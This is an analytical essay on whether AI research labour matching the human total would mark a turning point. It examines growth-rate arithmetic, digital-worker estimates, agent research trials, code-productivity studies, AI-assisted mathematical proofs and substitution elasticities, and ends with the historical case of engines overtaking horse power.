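The growth rate comes from multiplying two trends. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a slightly better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. MacAskill and Moorhouse convert this into a tenfold fall in price each year. Meanwhile, the hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. If each copy of a model costs a tenth as much to run and there is 2.5 times as much hardware, companies can run 25 times as many copies.

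This figure already includes progress in training. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and each year better algorithms get the same result from a third as much. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that companies use the whole gain to make an equally able model cheaper, although they could also use it to make a smarter one. Anthropic informally estimates that techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, might add another threefold gain. That would raise the total to 75-fold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse leave it out of their main figure.

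The figure of 25 looks slightly high for two reasons. First, it counts improvements in chips twice, because they contribute to both the fall in token prices and the hardware trend. The paper estimates that computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, so removing the overlap lowers 25 to about 18.5. Second, the paper supports its tenfold price fall with a rule that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model. But one derivation in its footnote requires a fourfold increase to halve the cost, and by that rule the price would fall only about threefold a year.

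Measured prices are better evidence than either rule, and they have kept falling. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance had dropped 13-fold a year since 2023. For hardware, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports another Epoch estimate, that the peak speed of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying 13 by 2.6 and removing the overlap gives 25 again. The chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because of one unusually good generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch expects slower growth.

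### What "500 times faster" compares

According to the paper, AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. The main text puts growth in human research effort at less than 5 per cent a year, while the tables use 4 per cent. A 25-fold annual increase in AI cognitive labour is growth of 2,400 per cent, which is 480 times the 5 per cent figure and 600 times the 4 per cent figure. The paper uses both "500x" and "600x".

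The trouble with dividing percentages is that the answer depends on the period. If we measure the same two trends by the month, using 4 per cent for people, AI grows 94 times faster. If we measure them by the decade, it grows 200 trillion times faster. Continuous growth rates, which are the logarithms of the yearly factors, avoid this problem:

ln 25 / ln 1.05 = 3.22 / 0.049 ≈ 66.

If human research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, it doubles about every eighteen years, while AI research effort doubles about every eleven weeks, a ratio of 82.

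The corrected gap is still enormous, so the main argument still holds. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also claim that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research labour would grow far more rapidly than before. This is true only if slowing means cutting annual growth from 2,400 per cent to 24 per cent. If instead everything took 100 times as long, AI effort would double only every 21 or 22 years, more slowly than human effort does now.

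How much slowing the argument can really stand depends on how much research a century of progress needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 reflects duplication, since researchers working at the same time often do the same things. The power of −2.4 reflects people finding the easy ideas first. When research effort grows 4 per cent a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.

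To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because new ideas then become harder to find at a faster rate. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, the requirement is somewhat higher, and the paper rounds it to 1,000-fold, or a doubling every year. The paper then adds another factor of ten for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which the next section discusses, bringing the requirement to 10,000-fold in a decade, or 2.5-fold a year.

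On the continuous measure, the growth rate of AI research effort could therefore fall to slightly less than a third of its present level and still produce a century's worth of progress in a decade. This margin is large, but far smaller than a factor of 100.

### How far away is parity?

All of this describes what happens after parity. To find the date of parity we also need to know how much research AI does now. Suppose AI effort is some fraction of human effort and grows 25-fold a year while human effort grows 4 per cent. The ratio between them then rises 24-fold a year, and

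years to parity = ln(1 / starting share) / ln 24.

Parity is 2.2 years away if AI does a thousandth as much research as people, and 4.3 years away if it does a millionth as much. The table adds three slower growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 12-fold for the coming decade if AI doesn't speed up its own development, and 5-fold for their conservative case.

| AI effort as a share of human effort | 25-fold a year | 12-fold | 5-fold | 2-fold |
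|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1.4 years | 1.9 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| One thousandth | 2.2 years | 2.8 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| One millionth | 4.3 years | 5.6 | 8.8 | 21.1 |

As with Kurzweil's brain estimate, a large error in the starting point matters less when growth is fast, but the table still spans almost twenty years from its top left corner to its bottom right. Nobody has measured the starting share, and the paper doesn't estimate it. It uses a hypothetical start of 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, about a hundredth of the roughly ten million people who do research today. If AI had been doing a hundredth of the human total when the paper came out in March 2025, and the 25-fold trend applied, AI would have matched all the world's researchers by about August 2026. Hardly anyone would say that it did. Either the share was much smaller or AI's contribution to research has grown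 more slowly than the number of copies.

The second explanation seems likely, because the 25-fold figure counts only how many more copies of an equally good model companies can run. If the model cannot do some necessary part of research, 25 times as many copies will not do it either, and the contribution depends on when a better model arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse seem to recognise this, since they argue for the arrival of parity mostly from test scores rather than the formula. They think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

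### Turning chips into workers

Several people have tried to estimate how many human workers a company's computers could equal. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. To convert tokens into workers, they tried three estimates of how many tokens make up one person's working day.

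| Conversion | One worker's day | OpenAI's digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of a brain, 10^15 operations per second | about 10^20 operations | about 100,000 |

The software tasks come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Denain and colleagues combined the two token methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They describe the estimate from the brain's computing power, 100,000 workers, as 500 times smaller, but it is only 70 times smaller than 7 million.

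The estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI explicitly covers only tasks AI can already do, so it is easy to misuse. Seven million is 70 per cent of the world's ten million researchers, and if each digital worker counted as a researcher, OpenAI alone would have been close to parity in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The number of copies is therefore no longer the obstacle to parity, but the fraction of a researcher that each copy is worth remains unknown.

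Token counts don't supply that fraction. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter come from stored prompts that the model has already read. Converting all the tokens an agent processes into working days would therefore mostly count rereading. Denain and colleagues based their estimate on tokens that GPT-5 generates, but they checked it against Google's figure of 35 trillion a day, which counts tokens processed.

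Converting AI's results into the hours people would have needed can overstate its contribution, because people would never have done some of that work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did in one year what would have taken 300 billion research-hours by experiment. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or fifteen times what all the world's researchers work in a year. By that count, AI passed parity years ago with a program that can do only one thing, but nobody would have spent 150 million researcher-years on those proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this problem by defining parity in terms of how much AI adds to research as a whole, though this definition also makes the starting share hard to measure.

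### A country of geniuses

The best-known image of a machine workforce is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which *Counting AGIs* quotes, he expects the computers that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Taken literally, two million copies at those speeds would do the work of 20 to 200 million people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* similarly projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times the speed of human thought, using 6 per cent of its computing power.

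Hardware forecasts can support the "country" and "datacenter" parts of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But "geniuses" is an assumption about what each copy can do, and the comparison depends mostly on it. *Counting AGIs* also quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could have run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words a second. Few people would have called those copies researchers, despite their speed.

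At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). He did not state a unit for measuring this capacity. According to Outlook Business' *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside in data*, his evidence was that AI had gone from struggling with school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and deriving new results in theoretical physics. This is evidence of how hard a problem AI can solve, but it does not measure how much intellectual capacity there is.

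Altman's forecast has no agreed unit, so people will be able to argue either way at the end of 2028 about whether it came true. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 5 × 10^23 operations per second by then, or roughly 6 × 10^13 for each living person. Measured this way, Altman would be right if matching a human brain takes less than that. Some estimates in Carlsmith's range are that low, but his best guess of 10^15 is well above it. Measured by research labour, Altman would be right if AI was already doing at least one nine-thousandth as much research as people when he spoke, and if its contribution then grew 25-fold a year.

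### Two rejected papers

One way to judge a copy's worth as a researcher is to give it a research question and ask experts to review the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how far one can control them. The other was about detecting changes in the character of the data fed to a model that works on tables. Agents got the same questions without seeing the papers, and they could not look up the findings because these were not yet online. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

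Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and five days, which the organisers extended to six. The agents handled the engineering well. Without human help, they reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

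The research went badly, and the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Bad luck probably doesn't explain this, because these reviewers had spent months on the same questions and their complaints were basic. One called the methods "bizarre". The other objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. A single rejection would otherwise be weak evidence of poor research, since NeurIPS's own experiments suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first one accepted.

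According to the logs, both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned to spend about two days exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The agents asked other AI systems for reviews, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats to the same findings instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

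This gives a rough test of the conversion into digital workers. Each agent spent a little over $1,000 on its model. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 to do an hour of a programmer's work, so at that rate each agent did 100 to 1,000 hours of work, or two and a half weeks to about six months. Opus 4.8 has different prices, so the figure could be some way off. It might be about right for software, but as research, the work produced a few minor findings that interested the authors and no real progress on either question.

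Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and Codex agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so the failures don't seem specific to one model or set of tools. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

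Agents may have done useful work even when a paper is rejected. A researcher who chose the question, judged the early results and left the engineering to an agent might save weeks. Agents have also beaten experts at AI research tasks where the goal is to improve a score, such as training a small language model faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a score. If most of it depends on improving a score, AI's share of AI research could already be large while its share of research in general is small.

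A later assessment suggests that the share is large at Anthropic, at least. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November that progress there had about doubled, though METR added that it wished the public had to rely less on its judgement.

### Replies about quality and about trends that end

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the objection that a million mediocre copies can't do the work of a scientist. Their calculation uses gains in training only to make copies cheaper to run, but companies tend to use models near the frontier of ability, so real AI research effort should grow faster than 25-fold. Small differences between minds can also have large effects. They point out that the top people in some fields get hundreds of times as much done as their colleagues, even though scientists have brains of about the same size and train for about as long. An AI researcher could also be an expert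 in many fields at once, or spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem.

This is a good reply once machines reach the level of strong researchers, but before then it is an argument against counting copies at all. One of the paper's own examples is Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people voting on moves that four world-class players had suggested. Kasparov won. If tens of thousands of weaker players together couldn't match Kasparov, a data centre full of agents with poor research judgement may not match one good scientist, and having 25 times as many of them next year may not help much.

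They expect the largest training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply, probably within a decade. If algorithms improve in proportion, by about 1,000-fold, and hardware for running models grows 10,000-fold, the combined increase would be 10^11-fold over ten years. That is slightly more than tenfold a year, well below the current rate of 25-fold a year. This estimate excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, to which they give roughly even odds.

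The paper's conservative case assumes that AI reaches parity only when training runs can no longer grow, that AI never accelerates its own improvement, and that the other trends also slow. AI research effort then grows about 5-fold a year, or ten million-fold over the decade. (The text gives ten billion-fold at one point, but the factors in its table multiply to ten million.) Under the paper's growth model, this is still enough for roughly three centuries of progress in ten years.

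So the conclusion holds even if progress slows a lot after parity. But even the conservative case starts from parity, and the trends might end before AI gets there. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that algorithms would keep improving after training runs stopped growing, and that abilities have risen quickly. In March 2025 they noted that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which would bring many month-long tasks within reach in three to six years. Progress has matched that forecast so far. METR's figure had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, according to Globaia, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. It would reach a working month after just over three more doublings, which at seven months each would be in early 2028, at the early end of the range. However, Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed because they stopped exploring too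 early, with time and money left over, rather than because the work took too long.

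## Whether passing the human total marks a threshold

People who compare machine and human totals usually expect something to change when the two are equal. Few of them write the argument out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. In some unit, the total that machines produce will pass the total that people produce at a certain time.
2. The unit measures cognitive output.
3. Passing the human total changes how progress behaves.
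4. So a rapid transition starts at that time.

### One unit for the whole argument

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true for the same unit, and such a unit is hard to find. If the unit is tokens, parity is easy to defend, because machines have either passed the human total or are getting close. But tokens are a poor measure of thinking. Research labour, which MacAskill and Moorhouse count in equivalent human researchers, is a much better measure, but nobody knows the machine total. It is a mistake to take the date from one count and the importance from the other, for example by concluding that science is about to speed up because AI writes more words than humanity.

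Defenders can reply that if machine output grows 25-fold a year, a tenfold error in the numbers moves parity by only about nine months, but this holds only if the machine total is already above zero and grows smoothly. The number of famous problems solved doesn't grow that way. According to Understanding AI, a language model first settled a fairly well-known open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI's model resolved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came exactly six months later. Nobody could have worked out that date from the number of copies of Claude in service. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

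### More code, and what became of it

Software is good for testing whether the value of output rises with its volume, because programmers leave records at every stage. They save each change as a "commit", bundle commits into a "pull request" to ask colleagues to accept the work, and eventually publish a release, which people may or may not use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of each developer's use of AI tools to compare people who took up a tool with similar people who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180 per cent. Releases rose by only 30 per cent. In four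 app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

The same tools made developers 2.8 times as productive if we count commits and 1.3 times if we count releases, with no measurable gain if we count what people used. Someone comparing machine with human output could choose any of these measures, and the date they got for parity would vary greatly with the choice.

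The extra code may be delayed at review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.09 times as many pull requests at a company with a "2x mandate". The company met its target by that count, but the title suggests that its reviewers could not keep up.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper from October 2026, looked at 224 organisations' public code for AI research and development. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with them. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its code. But among developers who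 run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to need longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds than human code. An extra pull request therefore either takes up somebody's attention or is merged without review, and in both cases counting pull requests overstates its value.

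The value might be larger than the release and usage figures suggest. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so total usage might stay flat even if the apps got much better. Developers may also use AI to repair old code, which improves a product without producing a new release. And companies may need years to reorganise their work around the new tools. But nobody knows how much larger the value is, so the number of commits still can't be used to measure it.

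### 722 manuscripts and one proof

An even starker example came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on a single day. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release. If each family stands for one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried.

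OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, and OpenAI revised another 14. OpenAI therefore withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent, which seems low, but readers had not had time to check most of the rest.

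Unreadable proofs may be a bigger problem than errors. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. A correct proof that no one can follow adds one to the count, but other mathematicians can do little with its ideas until somebody explains them.

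Some of OpenAI's work that autumn was clearly valuable. Bauschard reports that independent mathematicians have written up its October proof about matrix multiplication and extended it to more number systems. That proof counts as one manuscript, even though it matters far more than a typical one.

The November results make the same point more forcefully. The best-checked is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November after four checks:

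- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, as long as set theory itself is sound.

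The last check addresses the concern about using one computer program to check another's work. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in the others. The checkers also apply fixed logical rules, whereas Claude works with statistical patterns.

At the start of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predated AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

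The other claims are less secure. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Three independent programs have accepted Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a full review by people. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge as saying that the work goes far beyond earlier techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford added that the better-known question of P versus NP, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve, will still need new methods. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appeared correct in late November but had not been fully vetted, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped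 solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. By 28 November, no outside expert had checked any of the six papers that Google's agents had posted in one day.

Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann Hypothesis, told AFP that its proof was probably the biggest thing ever to happen in mathematics. If he is roughly right, that one verified result is more valuable than all 722 manuscripts. Any total that counts every result equally will therefore badly mismeasure value.

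A defender could reply that if a few results carry most of the value, and AI now produces some of them, then AI may be closer to parity in mathematics than any count suggests. This is a better argument than the one about tokens, but it requires a way to divide the credit. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. If the proof needed both of them, it doesn't belong wholly to either the machine total or the human one, so we can't calculate those totals by adding up results.

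### Can many weak workers replace a strong one?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's unit accounts for value by definition, since a copy that contributes nothing to research counts as zero. But their growth rate comes mainly from the number of copies, so it matters whether more copies can make up for less ability.

Sometimes they can. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is

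1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent,

and with 4,600 attempts it is 99 per cent. A company that can afford thousands of attempts will then look much more capable than any one of its agents.

This works only if each agent has some chance of success, the agents don't all fail for the same reason, and somebody can recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so their failures are less independent. Recognising the answer is easy in mathematics when a program such as Lean can check the proof, but much harder in open-ended research. In the case described in the previous section, the agents whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected had other AI systems to criticise their work, but still didn't find out that their whole approach was poor.

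OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the largest example of the many-agents approach. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites The Guardian's report that it took 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, while Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis for about six weeks. The problems differ and the figures don't include the computing that Claude used, so the two efforts don't fairly test numbers against ability. The origin of OpenAI's idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company reached its answer by the same route that he and Alpöge had been following, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. If the agents did start from that route, they relied on two strong researchers to choose the direction.

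*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, another paper from October 2026, separates the two kinds of progress in a formal model. Technology improves efficiency when it gets more AI labour from each unit of computing, and capability when it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The model allows for duplicated work, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's does. With their exponent of 0.75, multiplying the number of researchers by 25 speeds up progress by a factor of only 11.

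MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that ability can count for more than numbers, which is one reason they expect AI research effort to grow faster than 25-fold a year. They may well be right, but then the number of copies is a poor guide to when parity will come, because the date also depends heavily on how able each copy is.

### The best case for a jump at parity

Suppose the problems of measurement are solved and we can count machine and human research labour in the same unit. Suppose also that the two simply add, so that ten machine researchers and ten human ones make twenty. Then the growth rate of the total is an average of the two separate growth rates, weighted by size:

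growth of total labour = (1 − s) × g_h + s × g_m,

where s is the machine share of the total, g_h the growth rate of human labour and g_m that of machine labour. While s is tiny, the total grows at the human rate. When s is close to 1, it grows at the machine rate.

If machine labour grows 25-fold a year and human labour grows 4 per cent, the machine share of labour goes from 10 to 90 per cent in about 1.4 years. Over that time the ratio of machine to human labour rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The ratio grows 24-fold a year, so the time in years is ln 81 / ln 24. The table uses continuous growth rates (0.04 for people and 3.2 for machines) and converts the results back to yearly growth.

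| Time | Machine share | Growth of total research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months before parity | 1% | 7% a year |
| 8 months before | 10% | 43% a year |
| Parity | 50% | 5-fold a year |
| 8 months after | 90% | 18-fold a year |
| 17 months after | 99% | 24-fold a year |

Under these assumptions, parity is a special date. The machine share follows a logistic curve that is steepest at 50 per cent, so the growth rate of total labour rises fastest when the two totals are equal. This is the best answer to Kelly's complaint that an exponential has no special point, because total labour is the sum of a fast exponential and a slow one, and that sum does have such a point.

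The jump is in the labour input, however, and technology responds more slowly. At parity there is twice as much labour as people supply alone, which in MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model makes technology advance only 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as fast as it otherwise would. A tenfold speed-up requires 21.5 times as much labour, which arrives about eleven months after parity, and the speed-up takes longer still if ideas get harder to find. On the defenders' own assumptions, parity would therefore indicate that very fast progress is about a year away, which would still be extremely useful for planning.

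### When machines and people need each other

Simply adding machine researchers to human ones requires a strong assumption. One more machine researcher must be worth as much when there are a million for every person as when there is one, however few people are left to do what the machines cannot.

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If machine work gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work, and employers respond by using 2 per cent more of it relative to human work, σ is 2. If employers always need the two in a fixed ratio, like taxis and taxi drivers, σ is 0. If machines and people are interchangeable, σ is infinite, and total labour is the sum of the two.

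To see how much this matters, give machine labour M and human labour H equal weight and set both to 1 at the start. A standard formula for output is

output = (½ M^ρ + ½ H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Now let machine labour rise a hundredfold while human labour stays the same. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and output is ½ × 100 + ½ × 1 = 50.5. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is

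1 / (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1) = 1 / 0.505 = 1.98.

However much machine labour we add, output never passes 2. The table shows some other values.

| Elasticity σ | Output after a 10-fold rise in machine labour | After a 100-fold rise | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

An elasticity below 1 always produces a ceiling, but in the row for 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters. Anyone who argues that there can be no explosion because there must be some bottleneck needs to show that the bottleneck is tight.

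With σ at 0.5, the growth formula also turns upside down. The weight on machine growth becomes the *human* share of total labour, because the scarcer input now matters more. As machines go from half of all labour to 90 per cent, the growth of output falls from 5-fold a year to 43 per cent a year, so progress slows after parity. (The formula can't describe the years before AI, because it implies that research without machines would produce nothing.)

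Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent on tasks that AI can do and half on tasks that only people can do. If AI gets a hundred times faster, its tasks take half a day instead of 50 days, but the project still takes 50.5 days, so it runs only 1.98 times as fast. If only people could do a tenth of the original work, the project would run about 9 times as fast, and if they had to do a hundredth, about 50 times. The share of the work that only people can do has much more effect than the number of machines, so if there is a threshold in research, it probably lies where that share gets close to zero. AI labour could match the human total long before or after that.

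This is a problem even for MacAskill and Moorhouse's careful definition of parity. If people still have to do half the work, AI can roughly double the pace of research, which is about what doubling the number of human researchers would do. After that, running 25 times as many copies would add almost nothing. The claim that AI research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year *after* parity therefore needs separate evidence about what work would be left for people.

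Their extra factor of ten for slow experiments and scarce equipment adds less than nine months if growth is 25-fold a year. Such a factor is appropriate when enough extra thinking can overcome the obstacle. But if researchers cannot do without the experiments, extra thinking helps only up to a limit, and no fixed multiple of it can get past that limit.

### What the evidence says about research

The clearest estimate comes from software, where Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. At that value, multiplying machine labour by 2.8 in the equal-weight formula, to match the rise in commits, would raise output by 24 per cent. That is close to the 30 per cent increase they found in releases, though the match may be partly luck because the equal weights are only an assumption. They describe software production as a chain with weak links, in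 which people at the later stages limit the gains from AI at the start.

That estimate covers tools in use up to early 2026 and ordinary software, and research on AI itself could be different. AI research also uses a lot of computing, because researchers need to train models to find out whether an idea works. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore examines how easily labour can replace computing. That question would remain even if AI could do everything a human researcher does, because a million AI researchers might be waiting for the same computers.

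The two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so more or better researchers could keep progress accelerating on the existing computers. The second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If a company's computing grows tenfold but each frontier experiment also needs ten times as much, the company can run no more experiments than before. In this model, the elasticity of substitution is about 0, so extra labour is of little use without more computing.

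The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, Whitfill and Wu's baseline model is closer to the truth, but if the important questions show up only in the largest AI systems, their other model is closer. Their data on wages and research computing were incomplete, and they hope to run randomised trials. For now, their paper gives stronger evidence that the question matters than it gives for either answer.

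If the elasticity is near 0 and computing is scarce, nothing special happens at parity. Progress would depend on the growth of computing, which has been rapid for years, and a sudden abundance of researchers would mostly mean more of them waiting for computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes other possible bottlenecks, including the computing needed to train new models and the parts of research where agents can't yet help. Removing one might leave another limiting progress.

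The best reply is that these estimates come from a period when people did the research. A much more capable researcher might design an experiment that gives the same answer with a hundredth of the computing, or work out from theory that the experiment is unnecessary. Past data can't rule this out, because they cover only human researchers.

Mathematics gives the reply some support. Checking a long proof used to be a job for human experts and could take years. Volunteers using proof-checking programs checked a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines of code, in a day. Software took over a task that had seemed to need people, and understanding the proof became the bottleneck. But mathematicians need almost no laboratory equipment and can check an answer without experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in such fields, and less in particle physics or drug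 development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

### Horses and sums

Machines have passed human totals before, and we can look at what happened.

In the United States, mechanical power overtook muscle in the 1870s. The Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* puts the country's working animals at about 8.7 million horsepower in 1870 and all other sources, including steam engines, water wheels and sails, at about 8.3 million. By 1880 the figures were 11.6 million for animals and 14.7 million for the other sources. Adding human muscle, at perhaps a tenth of a horsepower per worker, moves the date of the crossing to around 1876.

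That decade falls in the middle of a huge transformation, but the crossing is hard to see in the growth figures. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person grew about 1.3 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870, and about 1.8 per cent between 1870 and 1913. That increase is far smaller than one would expect if passing the muscle total had set off a new kind of progress, and many other things changed over those ninety years.

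The number of horses and mules in the country went on rising for about forty years after engines passed them in total power, from roughly 8 million in 1870 to about 26 million around 1915. Engines and horses were complements, in the sense used above: as railways carried more goods between cities, horses were still needed to move those goods to and from the station and to plough the fields whose crops the trains carried. Their numbers fell only when cars, lorries and tractors took over these remaining jobs, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

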